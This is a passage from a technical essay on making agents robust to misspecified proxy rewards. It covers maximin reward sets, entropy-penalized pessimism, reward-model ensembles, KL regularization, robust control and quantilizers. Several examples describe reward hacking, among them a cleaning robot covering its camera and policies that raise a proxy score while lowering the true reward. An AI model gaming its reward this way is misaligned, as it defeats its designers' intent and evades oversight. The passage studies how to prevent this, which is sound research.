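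They also had to decide whether the imaginary opponent picks one reward function for the whole route or a new one at every step. The second option is more pessimistic, like a rectangular set of models, but it was much more reliable in their tests, probably because they drew only a limited number of samples of the weights. If the opponent picks once for the whole route, a single sample has to contain a bad weight for every kind of terrain. The follow-up *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes both options as ways of avoiding states whose reward is very uncertain.

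A robot that avoids whatever its designer did not consider will avoid good surprises too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such things. Their method also needs at least one candidate reward function that closely approximates the true one. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue color values, probably no linear reward function would be close.

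### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

Another way to build the set is to assume that the proxy works reasonably well for ordinary behavior. *Correlated Proxies* gives the example of a designer who wants to reduce commute times and rewards self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The paper's definition requires this correlation only in situations that arise under the reference policy. Elsewhere the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount, as they did in several realistic cases the researchers examined. A set that limits the error to a constant everywhere would exclude those cases.

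Liu and colleagues apply the maximin rule to all the reward functions that satisfy such a condition. They rescale the proxy to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the visits of the reference policy. Their set contains every reward function that has a given mean and standard deviation over those visits and a correlation of exactly $r$ with the proxy. This sets the zero and the unit by convention. The reference policy scores the same under every candidate, and the unit is one standard deviation of the reward.

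The worst case has an exact formula with a simple geometric explanation. Let $L(s,a)$ be the ratio of how often the new policy visits the state-action pair $(s,a)$ to how often the reference policy does. The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy, and it equals the average of $(L-1)^2$ over the reference policy's visits. For example, if the new policy drops the pairs that make up half of the reference policy's visits and visits the remaining pairs twice as often, then $L=0$ on the first half and $L=2$ on the second, so the χ² divergence is 1.

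Treat $L-1$, the proxy and the true reward as arrows, where the product of two arrows is their average product over the reference policy's visits. The improvement in true reward is the product of $L-1$ and the true reward. The departure $L-1$ has length $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Its component along the proxy is $g$, the gain in proxy reward, which leaves a sideways component of $\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$. The true reward has length 1 and a component $r$ along the proxy. Its sideways component has length $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ but can point in any sideways direction. In the worst case it points directly against the sideways part of the departure, so

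$$\text{improvement in true reward} \;\ge\; r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

The bound therefore rewards a policy for gains in the proxy and penalizes any part of its departure that the proxy does not account for.

Suppose the proxy labels half of the reference policy's visits good (+1) and half bad (−1), and its correlation with the true reward is 0.4. A policy that keeps the good visits in their original proportions and drops the bad ones has $g=1$ and a χ² divergence of 1. The sideways component is zero, so the true reward rises by exactly 0.4.

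A policy that keeps only 95% of the good visits has a χ² divergence of about 1.1. Its proxy gain is still 1, but its guaranteed improvement falls to 0.11. For a policy that keeps only two-thirds of them, the divergence is 2 and the guaranteed improvement is −0.52. The worst-case reward function for this second policy assigns −0.52 to the visits that the policy keeps, 2.23 to the good visits that it drops and −0.4 to the bad ones. Good visits are still better than bad ones on average, as they are under the proxy, but only because of the third that the policy drops.

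| χ² divergence (proxy gain of 1) | $r=0.4$ | $r=0.7$ | $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −0.01 | 0.46 |
| 5 | −1.43 | −0.73 | 0.03 |

For a positive proxy gain, the bound is positive only if $g/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is greater than $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. If $r$ is the cosine of an angle $\theta$, this threshold is $\sin\theta$, as in the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, except that the bound here weights distances by how often the reference policy visits each pair. When $r$ is zero, no policy can guarantee an improvement, because the set contains the negative of every reward function in it (measured from the reference policy's score).

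The bound covers only policies that keep to what the reference policy visits. The correlation does not constrain rewards elsewhere, so the worst case there is unlimited.

### Tests in five environments

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO, the method from *Correlated Proxies*, which maximizes the proxy reward minus a soft penalty on $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. They trained every policy on the proxy alone, in five simulated environments:

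- Self-driving cars merge into human traffic. The true reward depends on commute time, acceleration and the distance between cars, but the proxy replaces commute time with speed.
- A government chooses how strict a lockdown should be during a pandemic. The proxy omits the political cost.
- A controller gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to health, while the proxy measures the expected cost to the patient.
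- A robot waters tomatoes on a grid. The proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- A language model answers prompts. The proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.

Both methods require the ratio of how often the new policy visits each state-action pair to how often the reference policy does. In the three continuous environments (traffic, pandemic and insulin), a neural network estimates this ratio by learning to tell the two policies' visits apart. The original ORPO program trained this network too little, so Liu and colleagues also tested a version with more training. Scores in the table are gains over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The worst-case scores leave out visits to pairs that the reference policy never visited.

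| Environment | True gain, ORPO | True gain, maximin | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, ORPO with more training | Worst case, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | not tested | −0.1 |

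The maximin policy had the best worst-case score in every environment except the tomato grid, where ORPO with more training did better. Even there, the maximin policy spent less time in situations that the reference policy never reached. On the true reward, ORPO did better in three of the five environments, but the comparison gives it an advantage because its settings came from a search using the true reward, which a real designer would not have. In the pandemic environment, ORPO earned a lower true reward than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by the definition both groups use.

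A more serious problem is that all of the worst-case scores are negative, even though the reference policy scores exactly zero by construction. A correct solution to the maximin problem cannot score below zero, because the agent can always copy the reference policy. So either the training did not find the maximin policy, or errors in the estimated visit ratios made the worst case look worse than it was. Either way, the bound did not certify that any of these policies was an improvement, although the maximin policies did improve on the reference policy in all five environments.

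The results for other values of $r$ support this reading. Liu and colleagues trained maximin policies with nine values of $r$, from 0.1 to 0.9, in every environment except the language model one. These policies beat the reference policy on the true reward in only 13 of the 36 settings. In the traffic environment, the reference policy scored −1,004 before rescaling. The maximin policies for $r=0.3$ and $r=0.4$ scored −750 and −733, and the other seven scored between −1,034 and −1,428.

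The policies for $r=0.1$ fell below the reference policy in all four environments. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low $r$ to excessive caution. But under their formula, an extremely cautious agent would stay close to the reference policy, and in the traffic environment training even started from that policy. A failure in the optimization or the estimates is more likely. Liu and colleagues chose the values of $r$ for the policies in the table by worst-case score. How a designer could find the right value is a separate question.

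A less extreme test gave more encouraging results. For the traffic and pandemic environments, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of reward weights at each of several correlations and scored the trained policies on all of them. The maximin policy had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. This suggests the training made the policies less sensitive to errors in the proxy, even though it did not give a useful guarantee.

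### Using what is known about the reward

Many reward functions in the correlation set are implausible. One might reward a car for driving at 61 km/h and punish it for driving at 62. Control engineers dealt with implausible model errors through structured uncertainty. Liu and colleagues do something similar for rewards in a second version of their method. This version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with unknown nonnegative weights, so the opponent can choose only the weights.

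With this restriction, the guarantee became useful. The linear version's worst-case gain was 0.20 in the traffic environment and 0.65 in the pandemic environment when the opponent could choose any weights on the proxy's own features that satisfied the correlation condition. All the other methods scored below zero on this test, including the general maximin method, at −0.06 and −1.11. The linear version also had a higher true gain than the general one, at 16.5 against 12.7 for traffic and 3.7 against 1.3 for the pandemic.

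The worst-case weights also show a designer where a policy is vulnerable. For the traffic policies, the largest weight was usually on the distance between cars, which suggests checking that part of the reward first.

The guarantee depends on having the right features. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with the features of the true reward, which include commute time in the traffic environment and political cost in the pandemic environment. The linear version was trained without either feature, and its worst-case gain fell to −0.12 in the traffic environment and −0.17 in the pandemic environment. The general method's gains were −0.06 and −1.11, so the linear version was now worse in the traffic environment but still better in the pandemic environment. In the pandemic environment, the worst-case reward put most of its weight on political cost, the feature that the proxy had left out.

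## Pessimism by degrees

There is a middle ground between maximizing average reward and planning for the worst reward function in the set, however unlikely that function is.

Suppose a developer trains ten reward models to score a language model's answers. For one answer, eight give a score of 2 and two give −2. The average is 1.2 and the minimum is −2. The two low scores may be noise, or they may reflect a flaw that the other eight models miss. A formula from control theory and economics can assign this answer any score between 1.2 and −2, depending on one adjustable number.

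### An adversary that pays

The formula comes from an imaginary game. The agent has a believed distribution $p$, which here gives a reward of 2 a probability of 80% and a reward of −2 a probability of 20%. An adversary may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$, but pays for the change at a price of $\beta$ per unit of relative entropy:

$$D(Q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\log\frac{Q(r)}{p(r)}\Big]$$

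Relative entropy is zero if $Q$ and $p$ are the same and grows as they move apart. The answer's score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta D(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent call preferences of this form multiplier preferences. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, an online lecture, derives the solution. Let $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$, and let $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, which is $p$ tilted towards low rewards. Then for every $Q$

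$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta D(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta D(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log Z$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$, and its smallest value is zero, when $Q = Q^*$. The minimum is therefore

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Hahami and colleagues propose using this effective reward in place of a single reward model's score. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the average of $e^{-r}$ is $0.8e^{-2} + 0.2e^{2} = 1.59$, so the effective reward is −0.46. The adversary raises the probability of a reward of −2 from 20% to 93%. This lowers the expected reward to −1.73 and incurs a penalty of 1.27.

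If $p$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula reduces to $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$. For other distributions, this is a good approximation when $\beta$ is large.

| Price $\beta$ | Score | Variance approximation | Adversary's probability of −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 1.20 | 1.20 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 65% |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 | 93% |
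| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 | over 99.99% |

At $\beta = 0.25$ the approximation gives a score far below the lowest of the ten models' scores. The exact formula never gives a score below that minimum.

The penalty is also larger when the bad case is less likely. Moving all the weight onto cases with a total probability of $p$ incurs a penalty of $\beta\log(1/p)$. For the two dissenting models this is $1.61\beta$, which explains the −1.60 in the last row. For a one-in-a-million case it is $13.8\beta$, so such a case has little effect on the score unless it is worse than the others by roughly that much.

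### Distrust and dislike of risk

The same formula describes an agent that trusts its probabilities completely but dislikes variable results. QuantEcon credits this version to Jacobson (1973) and Peter Whittle (1981). In risk-sensitive control, the designer minimizes $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\text{cost}/\beta}]$ instead of the average cost, and the exponential gives large costs extra weight.

In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) proved that the two versions lead to the same decisions in problems that unfold over time. A decision maker who distrusts the model therefore behaves just like one who trusts it but is more averse to risk, so an observer can't tell them apart by their decisions alone.

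H∞ control belongs to this family too. In the game described earlier, the opponent incurred a penalty of $\gamma^2$ for each unit of energy in the disturbance. Adding a push $w$ to standard Gaussian noise produces relative entropy at a rate of $|w|^2/2$, so the two penalties match when $\beta = 2\gamma^2$. In the one-state example, an H∞ designer with $\gamma = 2$ chose a gain of 3.74. An engineer who believed the noise model but disliked variable costs, with $\beta = 8$, would choose the same gain. When $\beta$ is 2 or less, the problem has no solution because rare large deviations make the exponential average infinite whatever the controller does. With reward models whose scores are bounded, the average is always finite.

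### Sets of priors

Another way to limit the adversary is to let it choose without penalty, but only from a fixed set of distributions. Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed this rule, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. The agent scores each option by its lowest expected value over a set of priors. If the developer thinks the probability that the two dissenting models are right is between 10% and 40%, the answer is scored at 40%, which gives $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 2 = 0.4$. The rule reduces to averaging when the set has only one prior, and to strict maximin when it has every possible prior.

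Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms treat the set of distributions as part of the decision maker's preferences and don't explain where it comes from. Hansen and colleagues see robust control as a convenient way to fill this gap by starting from one model and including every distribution within a stated relative entropy of it. For any single decision, some penalty $\beta$ on relative entropy has the same effect as this limit, but the matching $\beta$ changes from one decision to the next.

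The two rules also respond differently to the size of the stakes. If every score in the example is ten times larger, the rule with a set of priors gives 4 instead of 0.4, while the formula with $\beta = 1$ gives −18.4, close to the minimum of −20. If the scores are ten times smaller, the set of priors gives 0.04, while the formula gives 0.106, close to the average of 0.12. The adversary in the formula therefore has little effect when little is at stake, but can bring the result close to the worst case when a lot is. Because $\beta$ is in the same units as the reward, a developer who rescales the reward has to rescale $\beta$ as well.

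Both rules start from a known set or a known model. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has studied agents that must learn which set is right. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and observes the outcome. In Kosoy's imprecise bandits, since renamed robust bandits, each hypothesis assigns every option a set of possible distributions rather than one, and an adversary can pick a different member of the set in every round. One hypothesis might be that a supplier delivers at least 60% of orders on time, with the timing of delays left unspecified. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis. For this supplier, that value is 0.6 per order.

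Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a fast algorithm for a special case in which the rewards and constraints are linear. Over $T$ rounds its regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They also showed that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard. The approach is attractive because a hypothesis can be true without being complete, which makes misspecification less likely. But the agent knows its reward function and is uncertain only about what its actions lead to (model uncertainty), so the result would need further work to cover an unknown objective.

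### What a penalty for departures already covers

Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually subtract a penalty of $\beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ from the reward, where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_0$ is a reference policy, such as the model before this training. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that maximizing a reward with a penalty of this general kind is equivalent to playing against an adversary that changes the reward function. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes the penalty protects against.

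For a single decision, the result follows from the formula above. Let $\pi_0$ play the part of the believed distribution, let $\pi$ be the adversary's choice, and use the difference between a true reward $r'$ and the proxy $r$ as the reward. Since the formula gives a minimum,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r'] \;\ge\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}_{\text{what training maximizes}} \;-\; \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{(r-r')/\beta}\big]$$

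The last term is the amount subtracted for error in the proxy. If the average of $e^{(r-r')/\beta}$ under the reference policy is at most 1, nothing needs to be subtracted, and the policy earns at least as much true reward as its penalized score in training. With many steps, the guarantee holds if every state meets this condition.

The exponential makes it expensive to overrate something that the reference policy does often, but cheap to overrate something it hardly ever does. The cleaning robot from an earlier section earns 1 per step for cleaning, and its proxy scores covering the camera at 5 instead of −5. If the reference policy covers the camera once in 10,000 steps, treating each step as a separate decision gives these results:

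| Penalty $\beta$ | Share of steps with camera covered | True reward per step | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.996 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.97 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 23% | −0.38 | −4.26 |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | −4.99 | −5.00 |

With $\beta = 2$, the robot almost never covers the camera, even though the penalty contains no information about cameras. For an action this rare, the penalty can offset a proxy error of about $9.2\beta$. The error here is 10, so the protection fails when $\beta$ is below about 1.1.

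The penalty protects much less against errors about common behavior. If the reference policy covered the camera on half of all steps, the error would reduce the guarantee by 8.6 even at $\beta = 2$. So it matters a lot whether the reference policy is safe. Liu and colleagues' correlation set, which leads to a penalty based on the χ² divergence, also gives different protection.

For this penalty, the lower bound is the useful result. The penalized policy is also exactly optimal for the worst-case reward function, which Husain and colleagues call striking, but this means very little because every other policy is optimal for it too. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the adversary's best response to the optimal policy makes the agent indifferent between its actions. With two equally common actions worth 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, for example, the worst-case reward is 0.62 for both.

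### Ensembles of reward models

The penalty for departures treats all unfamiliar answers alike, whether or not there is reason to doubt their scores. An ensemble, such as the ten reward models, gives more specific evidence about which scores to doubt, because its members' scores may differ more for some answers than for others.

Coste and colleagues (2023) tried three ways of combining the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues report that the two pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking in that study. The formula above covers all three rules. It gives the mean when $\beta$ is very large and the minimum when $\beta$ is very small. If the scores are Gaussian, it gives the variance rule with a multiple of $1/(2\beta)$.

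Hahami and colleagues recommend this multiple as a principled default, with $\beta$ taken from the penalty for departures that the developer has already chosen. This sets two penalty weights equal, which the theory does not require. They acknowledge that they did this for simplicity and that the weights serve different purposes. One reflects distrust of answers the reference policy would rarely give, and the other reflects distrust of the ensemble.

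They also recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, although this rule scored the example at −3.92 (or −4.49 with their formula for the variance of a sample, which divides by nine instead of ten). They do so because a small ensemble gives little information about the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance is uncertain, with a typical error of about 71% for five members. The exact formula has the opposite weakness, because a small ensemble often misses rare low scores. If 5% of all the reward models that the developer could have trained would score an answer at −2, there is a 60% chance that an ensemble of ten contains none of them.

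A more serious problem is that the members can all be wrong in the same way, as Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) noted. They too found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, but reported that the minimum could do worse than the mean when the ensemble was small or its members too similar. Suppose the people who compared the answers tended to prefer confident ones. All ten models may then give a confident wrong answer a score of 2, and the formula returns 2 for every $\beta$. The adversary can only change the weights of scores that the ensemble already contains, because relative entropy is infinite if the adversary puts any weight on something that $p$ rules out.

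Two tests from 2026 measured uncertainty in different ways. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used no ensemble. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers to grade-school math questions, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unfamiliar. A language model with 3 billion parameters then wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and the method picked the one with the highest score after subtracting a multiple of the prediction error. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, first at the number of answers that gave the best result, then at 512.

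| Questions | Reward model only | Familiarity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| Harder math (MATH-500) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

When answers were chosen by the reward model alone, having more candidates to choose from made the results worse. Pessimism removed most of this decline on the grade-school questions. But on the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding unfamiliar answers, and less from balancing reward against uncertainty.

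In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble of language models instead of reward models. They split the human comparisons into separate parts and trained one model on each. The combined system gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any member assigns it, after an adjustment, so it rarely produces an answer to which even one member gives a low probability. It consistently improved on the standard method for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and still did well with 34 billion.

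The adjustment is needed because comparisons between answers to the same question reveal only differences in reward, which leaves the zero arbitrary, as in the previous section. Barla and colleagues set a common zero by subtracting from each member's scores its average score on answers from the other parts of the data. Training on separate parts also makes the members' random errors more independent, but a bias shared by the people who made the comparisons would still appear in every part.

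### Implausible worst cases

Economists argued about many of these issues around 2000, when some began to apply robust control to monetary policy. Sims objected in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001) that worst-case reasoning can lead to choices that no consistent set of beliefs would justify. An agent that applies it separately to each decision may even accept a Dutch book, a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

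The set of priors from the earlier example can lead an agent to overpay for insurance. Suppose the agent will lose 1 if the dissenting models are right. It plans for a 40% probability that they are right, so it will pay up to 0.4 for insurance. In a separate decision, it will lose 1 if they are wrong. It now plans for a 90% probability that they are wrong, so it will pay up to 0.9. It may therefore pay 1.3 in total to avoid losses that were certain to add up to 1.

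A reply can draw on the work of Hansen and colleagues. If the order in which the agent and the adversary choose doesn't matter, the robust policy for a whole problem is also the ordinary optimal policy for a particular distorted model. An agent that solves the whole problem at once therefore acts as if it had consistent, though pessimistic, beliefs. The agent in the example would see that the uncertainty cancels out across its two losses, and would decline the insurance.

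This reply doesn't cover an agent that scores each answer separately, as Hahami and colleagues' formula does. Suppose one reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at −2, and another does the reverse. Giving each answer half the time averages 0 under both models. But the minimum score for each answer is −2, so an agent that uses the minimum prefers a third answer that both models score at −1, even though this is worse under both models than alternating between A and B.

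*Robust Control Made Simple* (Svensson, 2000) raises a different objection, which is that the worst model tends to lie at the edge of the set, where a reasonable person might think the truth very unlikely to be. In its example, a central bank responds to inflation without knowing how persistent inflation is or how strongly the bank's actions affect it. If the bank cares only about inflation, its robust response is the sum of the two limits on persistence divided by the sum of the two limits on the effect. If persistence is between 0.8 and 1 and the effect is between 0.1 and 0.3, the response is $1.8/0.4 = 4.5$. Reducing the lower limit on the effect to 0.02 raises the response to 5.6, however improbable an effect that small may be.

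Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, examined both sides of this objection using four models from the European Central Bank. The worst-case policy reduced expected performance only moderately. But they found that the prior beliefs that would justify this policy heavily favoured one of the four models. Sims recommended this kind of check, and saw worst-case methods as a useful way to suggest priors, which people can then reject if they make no sense.

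Penalizing the adversary answers part of Svensson's objection, because an improbable case then has to be much worse than the others before it matters. The penalty doesn't help when the improbable case is extreme. If an eleventh reward model scored the answer at −50, the formula with $\beta = 1$ would give −47.6, while the average score would be −3.5.

Hansen and colleagues also suggest limiting the adversary to models that the available data can't easily distinguish from the original. Suppose a developer believes that people are equally likely to prefer either of two answers, and the adversary claims that 60% prefer the first. If the adversary is right, 100 comparisons will typically favor its claim by odds of only about 7 to 1, so the developer has some reason to worry. After 1,000 comparisons the typical odds are over 500 million to 1, and a developer who has seen no such evidence can drop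 the claim from the set. This works well for answers that people have compared, but the data can't rule out any claims about kinds of answers that nobody has compared, which is where the developer most needs a limit.

Sims's remaining objection was that researchers guarded against the wrong errors. They allowed for errors in the coefficients of a linear model but assumed they knew whether inflation affects output in the long run, and they left out the possibility of interest rates reaching zero. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, emphasize a different problem, which is that economists too often dismiss model uncertainty as "second-order". But they agree that focusing only on bad outcomes can produce extreme policies that do poorly in normal times.

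Sims's complaint applies especially to reward models. The spread of scores within an ensemble is easy to compute, and it shows how much the scores depend on chance in training and on which comparisons each model saw. It doesn't show whether the comparisons left out something people care about, as the pandemic proxy left out political cost. Lowering $\beta$ makes the agent more cautious where the models disagree, but it can't create disagreement about something they all miss.

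## What robustness costs

The maximin and pessimistic agents of the last two sections gave up average performance for protection. In control, part of the disadvantage of feedback comes from a law that applies to every controller. The rest is conservatism, which means giving up performance to guard against cases that never occur. A better description of the uncertainty can reduce it.

### Bode's integral

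A disturbance such as a gust of wind contains many frequencies, and a feedback loop treats each one differently. The sensitivity $S = 1/(1+L)$ is the factor by which the loop multiplies a disturbance at a given frequency. Feedback helps where $|S|$ is below 1 and does harm where it is above 1. A law that goes back to Hendrik Bode's work on amplifiers in the 1940s fixes the total:

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(i\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi\sum_k \mathrm{Re}(p_k)$$

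The $p_k$ are the unstable poles, the rates at which deviations grow when the feedback loop is open. If there are none, the total is zero, so halving disturbances over one band of frequencies requires doubling them over an equally wide band, or amplifying them less over a wider one. If the plant is unstable, the total is positive, so the amplification outweighs the reduction.

The law holds for a linear loop with one input and one output, provided that the closed loop is stable and $L$ falls off faster than $1/\omega$ at high frequencies. An LQR loop satisfies $|1+L| \ge 1$, so it doesn't amplify disturbances at any frequency. It doesn't meet the last condition, because the LQR model assumes an actuator that responds instantly. In the one-state example with $K=3$, $L = 3/(s-1)$ falls only as $1/\omega$. With a small lag in the actuator, $1/(0.1s+1)$, the law applies, and the loop amplifies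 every disturbance with a frequency above 2.2, by up to 26%.

Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell and MIT, lectured on the law in 1989, and the lecture was later printed as *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003). He called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. Some theorists replied that a designer can spread the dirt in a very thin layer over an infinite range of frequencies. Stein answered that even a thin layer requires the loop to follow its design precisely over a wide range, and no physical system does. Above some frequency, which he called the available bandwidth, the engineer can count only on the loop's response dying away, so nearly all the dirt has to fit below that frequency.

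### The X-29

The X-29 was an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it unstable because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down, which cancels some of the wings' lift. In some flight conditions it had an unstable pole at $p = 6$ radians per second, so an uncorrected change in pitch doubled about every 0.12 seconds. Stein compared flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

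He put the available bandwidth $\Omega_a$ at 40 rad/s and wanted good performance up to $\Omega_1 = 3$ rad/s. The least harmful way to arrange the dirt is a flat layer. Suppose $|S|$ rises in proportion to frequency until it reaches a peak $M$ at $\Omega_1$, stays at $M$ until $\Omega_a$, and equals 1 above that. Bode's integral then becomes

$$\Omega_1(\ln M - 1) + (\Omega_a-\Omega_1)\ln M = \pi p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\pi p+\Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\Big)$$

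For the X-29, $M$ is about 1.73. Since $L$ comes no closer than $1/M$ to the dangerous point $-1$, the guaranteed phase margin is $2\arcsin(1/(2M))$, or 34°. When Stein smoothed the corners to get a loop that engineers could build, the margin was 35°, below the 45° that the military specification required.

Several teams had worked on the controller with modern design methods and argued at length about each other's mistakes. None found an acceptable design, and the aircraft flew only because it received an exemption from the specification. To guarantee 45° by this calculation, the X-29 would have needed twice the bandwidth, or an unstable pole below about 2.5 rad/s. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, but the X-29's was less than seven times.

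Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, checked this analysis against detailed NASA models of the aircraft. The integral held to every decimal place he calculated, and 40 rad/s was a reasonable figure for the bandwidth. Stein had attributed that figure to the bending of the fuselage and the speed of the flight computer, but Grauer traced it mainly to a slow actuator and the control law. Part of the control law had raised the bandwidth from about 25 rad/s, so the designer has some influence over how much bandwidth is available. Grauer also applied the method to a newer aircraft, the X-59, where it was too pessimistic, since the actual margins were acceptable. He concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design work. A given sensitivity peak guarantees only a minimum phase margin, so the calculation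 could not strictly rule out a 45° margin for the X-29 either.

### When to trust the estimate

The conservatism of a robust design is easiest to see by comparing it with a design that ignores uncertainty. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) analyzes the method of estimating a linear plant from data and then designing the optimal controller as if the estimate were exact. If the estimates of the matrices $A$ and $B$ are each wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the extra cost is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. An earlier robust method by Dean and colleagues allows for the error explicitly, but its bound on the extra cost is proportional to $\varepsilon$.

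The difference is large when data are plentiful. Estimation errors typically shrink as $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ measurements, so a hundred times more data reduces the certainty-equivalent bound a hundredfold and the robust bound only tenfold. But the certainty-equivalent controller needs a much smaller error than the robust one before it is guaranteed to stabilize the plant. Its bound also has a far larger constant, which grows with the fifteenth power of a measure of the problem's size, compared with the second power for the robust method. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness is important when uncertainty is moderate and that certainty equivalence performs better when it is small. Dean and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their experiments.

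A one-state example shows both regimes. Suppose the plant is $\dot x = ax + u$ with random noise and cost $x^2+u^2$, and the engineer estimates that $a = 1$ to within $\varepsilon$. The robust design minimizes the highest cost over that range, so it is the optimal design for $a = 1+\varepsilon$. The table gives the extra cost compared with the best controller for the true plant.

| Possible error $\varepsilon$ | Certainty equivalence, if $a=1+\varepsilon$ | Certainty equivalence, if $a=1-\varepsilon$ | Robust, if $a=1+\varepsilon$ | Robust, if $a=1-\varepsilon$ |
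|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 95% | 41% | 0 | 124% |
| 1.5 | unstable | 90% | 0 | 297% |

With an error of 0.1, the robust design can lose almost four times as much as certainty equivalence, though both losses are small. With an error of 1.5, certainty equivalence can fail completely. The robust design avoids this failure, but its cost is four times the optimum if the plant turns out to be stable on its own. For small errors, the robust design's loss in this example also shrinks as $\varepsilon^2$, so robust designs can do better than the linear rate in Dean and colleagues' guarantee.

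The result of Mania and colleagues also covers LQG. It is consistent with Doyle's counterexample because how small the error must be depends on the plant and the cost function. For Doyle's controller with $q$ and $\sigma$ at 10,000, an error of 0.01% is too large.

When the objective is wrong, the loss can again grow with the square of the error, as it did for a wrong LQR weight, or in proportion to the error, as with the gas and oil furnace. In either case, acting on the best estimate is reasonable if the error is known to be small everywhere, which is seldom true of proxy rewards.

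### Staying close to trusted behavior

A designer can use a proxy whose errors may be large by limiting how much the agent can favor any action. Jessica Taylor proposed such an agent, the quantilizer, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. The designer supplies a trusted distribution $D$ over actions, such as how often people choose each one. The agent ranks the actions by the proxy and picks one at random, in proportion to $D$, from the best fraction $q$.

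Each action in that top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and every other action has a probability of zero (except that an action on the boundary may get part of its share). So $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$ for every action. If $c(a)\ge 0$ is a hidden cost that the proxy leaves out,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}$$

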